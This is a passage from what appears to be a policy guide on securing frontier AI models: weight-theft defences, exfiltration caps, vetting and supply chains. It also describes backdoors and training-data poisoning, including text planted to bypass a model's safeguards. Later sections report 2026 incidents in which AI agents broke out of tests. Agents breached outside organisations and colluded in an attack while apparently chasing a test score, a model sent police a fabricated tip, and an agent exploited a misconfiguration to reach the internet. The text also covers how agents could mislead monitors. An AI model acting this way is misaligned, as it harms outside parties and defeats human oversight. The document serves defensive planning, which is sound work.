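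Some of the measures for the highest levels may take years to put in place. If an isolated facility takes three years to build, an operator that waits for tests to prove that it needs one will hold a dangerous model for three years without it. However, a stolen model would lose its advantage quickly, because others could soon train an equivalent with much less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would halve 4.5 times in three years, so matching the model would take only about one twenty-third of the compute by the time the facility opened. The facility is therefore worth building mainly for later models.

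Much of the disagreement is about who could do the most harm with stolen weights. If the main danger is small groups, SL3 blocks the criminals and insiders most likely to supply them with weights. If the danger is a rival state obtaining a model that automates AI research, SL3 is too weak, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend roughly SL4. An operator that expects to build such a model should put SL3 in place and start now on the slowest parts of SL4, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. RAND gives similar advice to operators that must move up several levels within a few years.

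### A stated level with no test behind it

An operator can announce a security level even if no one has tried to break in the way an attacker of that level would. RAND's benchmarks include tests that become harder with each level. SL1 requires only internal reviews, and SL2 adds mandatory external ones. SL3 requires an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, the testers must include people with experience of intelligence agencies, and they repeatedly try to exfiltrate the weights.

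RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a compliance regime, so an operator that claims SL3 usually decides for itself whether it has met that level. Google DeepMind adopts the goals of each level but not the benchmarks, which contain the tests. It conducts penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, but its framework does not specify a test that a system must pass to count as SL3. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not check whether its protections work.

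A hypothetical operator claims SL3. It has strict access rules and an insider-threat programme, and it passes a yearly audit of its documents. Two years ago, a research team copied the weights to a second cluster for an experiment and forgot to delete the copy. It does not appear in the documents, and an attacker who finds it avoids most of the defences. A team told to reach the weights by any route might well have found it first. Real breaches can also start far from the main defences. According to RAND, the breach at LastPass, a password-management company, began when an attacker exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

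Anyone judging a stated security level should ask for the most recent test and find out which attacker it imitated, what access the testers started with, how long they had, whether they reached the weights, and what the operator changed afterwards. A test by two people over two weeks resembles an OC2 attack. If they fail to get in, that is little evidence of SL3, unless the operator gave them a head start such as the design documents and an employee's login.

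## Putting the security baseline in place

After deciding which attackers to stop, an operator has to choose controls that would stop them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists 25 security objectives in Appendix 4, along with the measures for achieving them. An operator can phase in the measures as its model becomes more capable, and several apply only "as appropriate". Two signatories with different Security Goals could therefore apply the same measure at very different strengths.

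Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out a much stricter baseline for operators that expect a leading state to make their model a top-priority target. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from the leading AI companies. The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which means it keeps the catalogue's text and adds instructions for particular controls. Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families and concentrates on those that take years to prepare, so it isn't a complete baseline by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* describes the more ordinary security practices of the association's member companies.

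### An inventory of every copy

The Code requires a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores weights. During training, engineers save snapshots of the model so that they can resume after a fault. A run that saves one every six hours for 90 days produces 360 snapshots, and the later ones may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. Researchers then copy some of them to other machines for experiments, and the registry helps the operator track those copies. Signatories also control access to each registered device and set an alert for when weights are copied to a device they don't manage.

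A registry needs little equipment. The work falls mainly on researchers, who have to record their copies and delete them afterwards. An inspector can test the registry by searching an unlisted storage cluster for files the size of the weights. Under the Code, an operator's security duty for a model ends when it securely deletes the model, but it can't prove that it has done so without a reliable registry.

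### Access and approval by a second person

The Code's general access measures include strong passwords, limits on sharing devices and accounts, and a separate network for guests. They also include "zero trust", under which the system checks the user and device even when a request comes from inside the operator's network. Together, these measures make it harder for an intruder with one password to reach the weights.

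Signatories must also limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a given year is about 39% with 500 people and about 5% with 50.

Appendix 4 does not require a second person's approval, but the Frontier Model Forum recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on any security-critical task. Under the SL5 Standard, two authorised people must approve an operation on the weights, and at least one must come from the most heavily vetted group. The operator can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

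Joint approval stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen login, but not two people working together or an approver who agrees without reading the request. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. Joint approval also causes delays, which do the most harm when a system fails at night and the second approver is asleep. If staff are ignoring the rule, the logs may show one person both requesting and approving an action, or approvals that arrive seconds after each request.

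### Encryption and confidential computing

Under the Code, signatories encrypt weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security. They keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the Code allows decryption, but only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Encryption protects against someone who steals a drive or taps a cable, but not against an intruder who controls the machine while it is running the model.

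Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor runs the model in an isolated area that even the machine's administrator can't read, and produces signed evidence, called attestation, of the code it has loaded. The operator can withhold the decryption key until it has checked this evidence. The Code calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", which is sensible because the protection is incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Commercial suppliers' designs also don't address physical attacks. An attacker might also combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

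An operator that loses the only key to its encrypted weights can't recover them. The Forum recommends backups, but each backup is another copy to register and protect. Common signs of weak encryption are keys stored beside the weights, decrypted files left on a disk after a job, and attestation evidence that nobody checks.

### Hardened interfaces

Most staff need only a program that runs the model and returns its answers. Hardening this interface means making sure nobody can use it to extract the weights. The Code calls for software that can access the weights to undergo either a review by a security team or an automated review at least as strict as the one the operator uses for its other sensitive code. It also suggests limiting how quickly such software can produce output.

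The SL5 Standard puts a model's weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the operator's internal network. Only code that the operator has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and researchers can't write and run code interactively. If a researcher can open the weights in an ordinary programming session, the operator hasn't hardened its interfaces. These restrictions mainly burden people who study or modify a model's internals, since they may want to try dozens of small changes in a day. Other experiments can run outside the enclave under looser rules.

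### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are so large, an operator can slow a theft down by limiting the total amount of data that can leave the systems holding them. Consider 2 terabytes of weights on a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second:

2 x 10^12 bytes x 8 = 1.6 x 10^13 bits

1.6 x 10^13 bits / 10^9 bits a second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

An intruder could steal 2,000 gigabytes of data while the staff are away overnight. If the operator caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 200 days. The SL5 Standard requires hardware to enforce the cap, so that it still works if an intruder takes control of the software or nobody notices the theft.

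At about four bytes per token, a cap of ten gigabytes a day allows 2.5 billion tokens, more than most research teams would need. But if an average answer takes 2 kilobytes, the cap allows only 5 million answers a day, too few for a popular public service. The approach therefore suits models that a company uses internally, and the SL5 Standard is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. An operator can reduce outgoing data by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by combining results before they leave the enclave.

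Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a specific cap, since the right figure depends on the attacker and the size of the model. Making the theft take two hundred days may not be enough against a state, because the most advanced intrusions often go undiscovered for years. To make it take three years, the operator would have to lower the cap to about 1.8 gigabytes a day.

Even a low cap leaves several ways out:

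- Someone can carry the weights out on a drive. The SL5 Standard itself requires encrypted drives for transfers above the cap, so guards will sometimes see staff moving them legitimately.
- An attacker can leak the weights slowly. Using a tenth of the 10-gigabyte allowance, the theft would take five and a half years but would be harder to distinguish from normal traffic. If the operator keeps the weights in three enclaves with separate caps, an attacker who controls all three can take a third from each and finish in 67 days.
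- An attacker can make the model smaller first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, which can leave in 50 days, usually with some loss of quality. A distilled model a tenth of the original size needs only 20 days.
- Training methods and passwords are small. A gigabyte of source code takes less than two and a half hours, even if the operator spreads the daily allowance evenly over the day.

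The operator therefore needs monitoring as well as a cap. NIST's catalogue also calls for exfiltration tests, in which testers could try to send out a harmless file as large as the weights. An operator that has never run such a test can't be sure that its cap covers every connection.

### Buildings and equipment

The Code limits access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to people who need to be there, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices. These measures are meant to stop someone from removing a drive, plugging in a recording device or tapping a cable.

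The SL5 Standard borrows from the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secret material. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. The standard forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allows windows only where safety codes require them. Because electronic equipment emits signals an attacker may be able to interpret, racks holding the weights need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

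These measures are expensive to add to an existing building, and they prevent staff from bringing in their phones or joining video calls from inside. The Code's version is much cheaper and leaves most of them out. Signs that even the basic measures are missing include visitor badges that open the server room and contractors who work there unaccompanied. An operator that rents its data centres should check whether its contract allows it to inspect them, because otherwise it can't verify the landlord's security.

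### Staff vetting and insider threats

Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who can, or might reasonably become able to, read or change unreleased weights or manage access to them. They must also train staff to recognise insider threats and periodically test employees' integrity. The Code doesn't describe these tests, but one could involve asking an employee to break an access rule and seeing whether they report the request.

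Background checks are better at finding past problems than at predicting future ones. A foreign agency may recruit an employee who had a clean record when hired. The SL5 Standard therefore sorts positions into five sensitivity levels and requires repeat screening, every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees from the third level up must report foreign contacts, and those at the top accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The operator also monitors staff more closely at each higher level.

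Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, and they aren't sure it is strong enough. A company can use only the records the law lets it see. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring, and it isn't clear how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard. Strict vetting also slows hiring and puts off some good candidates. Gaps tend to appear around people who don't fit the usual process, such as a contractor nobody checked or a researcher who changed teams but kept their old permissions.

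### Suppliers

Appendix 4 has no measure specifically for suppliers, which is surprising because a chip altered in the factory could defeat the encryption and isolation that depend on it. Nine of the SL5 Standard's 43 controls are in its supply-chain family. They include an inventory of suppliers, contract terms that also bind subcontractors, and X-ray or electrical inspection of critical components. The operator also tests a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) and keep the host computer out of protected memory.

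The standard also recommends buying from several suppliers, but few companies make the most advanced AI chips. Using several suppliers is easier for other equipment. On each link between sites, for example, the operator must install two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

These controls can delay deliveries and reduce the operator's bargaining power with suppliers. An operator without them usually knows which companies it pays, but not who supplies those companies. Cloud companies that distribute a model are also suppliers, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends licence agreements that extend the operator's security controls to their systems.

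### Logging and penetration testing

The Code requires tools that detect suspicious activity on all networks and devices, and a security team to follow up on their alerts. Logging shortens the time an intruder has, though it doesn't keep anyone out. In the example above, the 200 days are useful only if someone notices the theft before that time runs out. The Forum adds "compromise assessments", in which specialists look for evidence that someone has already broken in.

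Most of the cost of monitoring is skilled staff, who must be available day and night and will spend much of their time on false alarms. An inspector can check whether anyone reads the alerts by asking how the team handled the last ten. The inspector can also ask whether administrators are able to erase the records of their own actions.

Signatories must conduct frequent red-teaming, or simulated attacks, and pay outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems. They need independent external reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and they judge that themselves. The Code doesn't specify how often to test or which attacker to imitate, although the results are supposed to show that the operator meets its Security Goal. Testers with detailed knowledge of the defences can become a security risk, so the operator has to vet them and control what they keep. If the same flaw appears in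 two consecutive test reports, the operator isn't acting on the results.

### How the published baselines compare

The UK government published its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, based its technical specification TS 104 223 on the code. Both documents are broader than the other baselines because they apply to AI systems of any size and to organisations that only use them, but they are less detailed about protecting weights.

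| Subject | EU Code | SL5 Standard | Forum | UK code and ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Models with systemic risk | Models that leading states want most | The most advanced models | AI systems generally |
| Inventory | Registry of every copy of the weights | Inventory of suppliers; the rest left to existing baselines | Labels for sensitive data, up-to-date access records | Inventory of AI assets |
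| Access | Approved people and programs, reviewed every six months | Two people for operations on weights | Two or more administrators for critical tasks | General access controls |
| Encryption | Storage and transit, and during use "as appropriate" | Also between chips, with protection during use | Storage and transit | General duty to protect sensitive data |
| Outgoing data | Rate limits suggested, without a figure | Cap enforced by hardware, without a figure | Monitoring for unusual activity | Rate limits on customer interfaces |
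| Staff | Background checks, training and integrity tests | Five levels of vetting and monitoring | Training and monitoring | Security training |
| Suppliers | No specific measure | Nine controls | Licence terms for distributors | Supply-chain security |
| Hidden changes | Checks for tampering with training data | Screening of all outside data, signed code | Backups in case of tampering | Records of data sources, checksums for shared components |

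Under all of these standards, an operator should control access, train or monitor its staff, and test its defences. The standards differ mainly in how much protection they require against a determined attacker. An operator that follows the Forum's practices has a reasonable foundation but would still need background checks and a registry of weights to satisfy the EU Code. An operator that follows only the UK code would need to add considerably more.

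NIST has yet to publish a baseline for companies that develop large models. It plans five overlays, including one for developers, under its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By then the project page listed an August 2025 concept paper and a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, but no developer overlay.

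The working assumption in NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026) is that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate baseline in place, so an operator can prepare for the overlays by adopting that baseline now. The overlays will be optional, and NIST expects organisations to use as many or as few of their suggestions as they find relevant.

### Measures that need years of preparation

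An operator can introduce a registry of weights, multi-factor authentication and second-person approval fairly quickly, but shielded buildings, new chip features and a large vetted workforce take much longer. The SL5 Task Force wants operators to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They can do this only if they have already prepared the slowest parts.

Chips are the hardest part to speed up. The manufacturer has to include security features before it finalises the design, and an operator can't add them to chips it has already bought. If an operator wants suitable chips installed by mid-2028 and delivery takes two years from the design stage, it should give the manufacturer its requirements by mid-2026. An operator that misses that date may have to accept less secure chips and compensate with stricter physical security and fewer people on site.

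The Code lets operators phase in security as a model improves. This works well for measures that take weeks, but not for those that need a new building or chip. A plan to "adopt SL5 when needed" is therefore credible only if it includes construction dates, equipment orders and a vetting programme that has already started.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links against a state. If it can't, staff will have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. They also question whether a company can meaningfully certify its own secure facilities. An operator would be wise to settle both design questions before committing to a site, since either could change what it needs to build.

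### Protecting a model from hidden changes

Information security traditionally has three aims: keeping secrets, preventing unauthorised changes, and keeping systems available. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that AI companies neglect the second. Companies have a strong commercial reason to prevent outages because customers complain about them. RAND's report provided a framework for preventing theft of the weights, but no equivalent existed for integrity, meaning freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. Baselines that grew out of concern about theft tend to have the same gap.

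An attacker may damage a model so that it performs badly, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage. Ordinary performance tests have a good chance of catching this. The attacker may instead make the model serve their purposes, for example by training it to write insecure code whenever it sees a particular phrase. This is called a backdoor, and the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. A future model might pursue an attacker's interests without any trigger, although Banerjee and Aarne don't think current models are capable enough to do this.

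Controls against theft do little to stop an attacker from corrupting a model, because the attacker doesn't need to take anything out. A cap on outgoing data is irrelevant, and encryption protects a corrupted model as well as a sound one. The attacker may not even need to break in. Large models learn from public text and code, so anyone can publish poisoned material and wait for an operator to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text allowed users to bypass the model's safeguards.

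A small amount of poisoned training data may be enough to compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents created a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model. The largest operators' models are much bigger, so the result may not carry over to them, but it suggests that training on more data doesn't by itself protect a model. If an operator collected 10 billion documents and inspected a million at random, it would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250.

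The Code covers integrity only partly. It treats sabotage by models as an insider threat, requires checks on people who can change the weights, and directs operators to check training data for signs of tampering. However, its six measures for protecting stored weights all deal with unauthorised copying or access, and none requires the operator to verify that the weights it releases are the ones it trained.

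The SL5 Standard gives integrity the same status as secrecy. An operator must hold all outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically, and have people review at least a sample of the flagged items. It must also record which version of the detector screened each item, so it can rescreen the data when detection improves. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing method reliably detects poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. Screening is still worth doing because it stops cruder attempts, but an operator shouldn't assume that data is safe because it passed.

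Banerjee and Aarne propose four lines of defence: securing the systems used for training, auditing the data, testing the finished model for suspicious behaviour, and monitoring it in use. They consider all four underdeveloped, but an operator can take some basic steps at little cost. It can separate permission to change weights from permission to read them, and require a second person to approve changes. It can also record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for every snapshot and check it again before release. A mismatch means the file has changed. A matching checksum doesn't rule out poisoned training data, so the operator also needs records of where its data came from to trace any backdoor it discovers later.

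## Containing models during training and testing

Containment restricts the model itself, whereas most controls in a security baseline keep people away from it. Few requirements covered containment in detail before 2026, because drafters mainly expected people to attack AI systems. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) presented a working definition of an AI incident that treated the AI as the victim or target.

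In 2026, AI agents broke into a company that had no part in the test they were taking. An agent is a model connected to software tools, which it uses to work through a task in many steps. The EU's Code already treated a model as a possible insider threat to its operator, but that year's incidents showed that operators also have to protect outsiders from their models.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share models and data, from 11 to 13 July, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have worked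 in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. An agent pursuing a good score can therefore cause a serious intrusion without any hostile person behind it.

Other operators disclosed incidents over the following months. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga described several in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's first disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

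| Operator | Date in 2026 | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| Google | May | A Gemini model committed a breach | Google took about four months to confirm it |
| OpenAI | June | An agent breached the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency | OpenAI notified Australia after 84 days, in September |
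| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI identified them as the likely source a week after the attack ended |
| Anthropic | 18 July | A model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police | Nobody detected it for 72 days |

Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and problems with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other, so the test machines were connected to the internet even though the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A malicious software package from one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 outside systems, including a security vendor's.

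Nobody has a reliable total of incidents. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and its author thinks the true figure is over 80. About half reached an outside party. The author's company sells security services, so he has a reason to estimate high. But OpenAI alone informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The number of organisations informed can't be compared directly with the number of incidents, because one incident can affect many organisations and a notice doesn't prove that a breach occurred.

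### The federal practices and their definitions

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (which defends US civilian networks) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices, grouped into five stages, for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The document uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI.

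| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls; 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Inform the public |

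A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they can be implicit. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent keeps trying to reach a forbidden address and the network blocks every attempt, the operator should probably record a near-miss.

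NSA's press statement (2026) is looser than the definition in the document itself, referring to actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An operator that relied on the statement might ignore an escape that it stopped inside its own network, so operators should use the document's definition.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The TechRadar article calls this exclusion a blind spot for companies that use agents. However, NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident would normally cover the hacker's attack, so the operator must still respond under its ordinary procedures.

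Misconfigured tests are harder to classify. Suppose an operator tells a model to attack a simulated company, but a network error connects the model to a real one. If the model attacks only the target it was given, the operator arguably instructed the action. If it also attacks other systems, it has probably exceeded the task and caused a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA include among their examples an agent exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error, which suggests that an operator's mistake doesn't exclude an event from the definition.

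The agencies don't specify how serious an action must be to count as "significant". They recommend that each operator set its own indicators and severity scores, and they leave common scores for future work. Until common scores exist, a company that reports three incidents may have better containment than one that reports none, because it may be counting less serious actions.

### The decision to start a run

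Organisations should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* both report this recommendation from the document. It makes someone with authority over the budget and schedule responsible for a decision that an engineer under pressure to finish a test might otherwise make alone.

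Leaders who want a test's results may be too easily satisfied by its risk assessment, so they should set limits before they see the assessment, as the EU's Code requires. For a test of hacking ability, one limit might be that no single failure can give an agent access to the internet.

One assessment can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review. That is reasonable when an operator repeats the same test on the same model. A new assessment makes sense if the model has gained abilities since the last one, or if someone has added a tool or changed the network.

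OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI models are difficult to analyse as rigorously as systems in those fields, since new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

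### One test run from start to finish

A hypothetical operator wants to know how well a new model can attack a company's network. It plans to run 200 agents for two days against a simulated company.

The assessment starts with what the agents could do if containment failed. Staff list the systems the test machines can reach, the passwords stored on them, and any way an agent could copy the model's weights or run the model without monitoring. They estimate how likely each failure is and propose controls. A senior executive then accepts the remaining risk in writing or sends the plan back.

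Next, the operator restricts the agents' access. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use machines, communication between agents only through intended channels, and a network that blocks every address not on an approved list. The operator should also tell the agents the scope and limits of the task, but instructions cannot replace these restrictions, and incorrect instructions can increase the risk. A model told that every target is simulated may be more likely to attack a real one. Before loading the model, an engineer should therefore try to reach an outside address from the test machines. This takes minutes and has a good chance of revealing an open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests.

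Monitoring covers the model's reasoning and outputs, the harness, the machines and the network. The TechRadar article points out that these four layers omit the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. Those systems keep their own records, which an agent is less able to alter, so the operator should collect them too. Agents must not be able to change the monitoring logs. Many monitors are AI models that read the agents' output, which could contain text designed to mislead them, so the monitors also need protection. The operator can also plant canaries, such as a dummy password that no agent has a legitimate reason to use, so that any attempt to use it is a sign of an escape.

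The operator has to decide in advance what will stop the run. If each of the 200 agents takes 30 actions a minute and an engineer needs ten minutes to answer an alert, the agents will take 60,000 more actions before the engineer responds. An automatic stop is therefore safer for clear violations, such as contact with an unapproved address. It should also pause similar agents, since they may share the fault. The Vanguard USA adds that shutdown policies should cover monitors that fail or show signs of tampering. False alarms will interrupt some runs, but restarting a two-day test does much less harm than breaking into someone else's network.

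Stopping the agents can destroy evidence, because a single-use machine normally erases its contents when it shuts down. The operator needs to send logs to separate storage throughout the run and save the machines' state before wiping them. Investigators also need the exact version of the model, the attempted actions that the controls blocked, and the record of the model's reasoning. They may not be able to recreate the event, since a model can respond differently to the same input. If investigators use AI to analyse the logs, the agencies recommend cross-checking the results with a model from a different family and having people verify the key facts. Any saved weights count as another copy to be listed in the operator's registry.

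If the agents reached an outside system, the operator should first notify the system's owner, even if the agents only used the system to reach another target. The operator should then file legally required reports with the authorities, followed by voluntary reports, which also cover near-misses, with NIST and the NSA. Waiting for a complete explanation before notifying the owner leaves the owner exposed. An owner notified after 84 days may already have deleted the logs needed to find out what the agents changed.

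Before a restart, the operator rebuilds the test environment from verified copies and confirms that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown controls work. It can replay the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. The executive then reviews the assessment again and records why the remaining risk is acceptable.

If an agent scores well through an unauthorised action during reinforcement learning and the operator keeps that attempt in the training data, later versions may repeat the action. Penalising only the attempts that monitors caught is also risky, because training could then favour behaviour that the monitors miss. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning a response that avoids both outcomes, but nobody has shown how to guarantee this.

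OpenAI carried out a restart of this kind in the autumn of 2026. It had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. Reuters dates this to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gave 20 September. According to Singh, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October with additional safeguards. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. An operator's own checks may therefore miss weaknesses that outsiders can find.

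### Internet access and outside testers

A simulated network limits the harm an agent can do, but it is expensive to build and may be less realistic than the internet. An agent that can't find a flaw in a small simulation might still find one among millions of real websites. A live connection is realistic but puts other people's systems at risk, usually without their consent. As a compromise, an operator can store copies of web pages inside the test environment, or allow access to a few approved sites through a monitored gateway.

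After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers: sandboxes, virtual machines that separate a model's work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

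Using several barriers helps because configuration errors become likely over many tests. If one barrier has a 1% chance of being misconfigured on each run, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is about 63% (1 - 0.99^100). With a second, independent barrier that has the same error rate, the chance that both fail on the same run at least once in 100 runs is about 1%. The barriers aren't independent if the same person configures both from the same mistaken instructions, so two people should set them up separately.

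OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape, so that it can find weaknesses before a real test exposes them. But a model that succeeds could end up on the live internet. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using AI for such tests only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. The operator therefore needs another working barrier behind the one it is testing.

In-house testing avoids handing a dangerous model to another company and leaves no doubt about who controls the network. Contractors can bring skills the operator lacks and have less interest in a favourable result, but the handover can cause misunderstandings. Anthropic and its partner could both assume the test was offline because neither had confirmed it. A testing contract should name the person who checks the network before each run and specify who may stop the test, who keeps the logs and who notifies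 victims. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities.

### Whether containment needs rules of its own

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organisation, thinks established security practice would have prevented most of the harm. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) argues that large companies failed to take basic precautions when they tested models on systems connected to the internet. The companies discovered most incidents long afterwards because their monitoring was poor. In an earlier article, *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) wrote that stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face attack. They want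 new legislation to close gaps in existing law and focus on risks that the incidents have demonstrated.

The federal practices give this view considerable support. Of the ten technical measures in the first practice, the agencies link eight to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and a ninth to SP 800-61, NIST's ordinary guide to incident response. The tenth, which advises telling agents the limits of their task, has no such link. Anthropic's open connection was also an ordinary mistake, of a kind security teams have known how to catch for decades.

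The case for separate duties is stronger once an incident has begun. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Incident procedures written for conventional software may be incomplete for AI, according to the workshop report quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Disconnecting an infected computer is a standard response to a break-in, but it may not stop an agent that is working through several connected services at once. Ordinary procedures also include no steps to prevent the next round of training from reinforcing the behaviour that caused the incident.

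Some harmful actions don't involve a security breach, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police or an agent spending its operator's money without permission. A security team looking for intruders could overlook both. A year before the Hugging Face attack, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for dedicated emergency procedures for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI.

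The two positions differ more on what the law should add than on engineering. Ordinary security rules can require sandboxes, network limits and monitoring, and EFF is right that enforcing those rules would address the failures seen so far. But they don't usually require an executive to accept the risk of a test before it starts, or a company to report an agent that nearly escaped. Drafters could add those duties, along with rules for safe retraining, without writing a second set of technical controls. NIST is considering a similar division for SP 800-61, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

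## Carrying out the risk assessment

An operator's assessment before a test run covers what could go wrong during that run. The assessment before a release has to cover much more, because anyone may use the model and some people will try to misuse or steal it. The EU's Code has the most detailed procedure for this assessment. The American state laws leave most of the method to the operator's own framework, so an operator covered only by those laws can use the Code as a template.

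Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for designing, running and analysing most model tests. If the results show that new safeguards are needed, the operator needs more time to add them. A company that schedules its launch four weeks after training ends leaves no time for this.

### Identifying the risks

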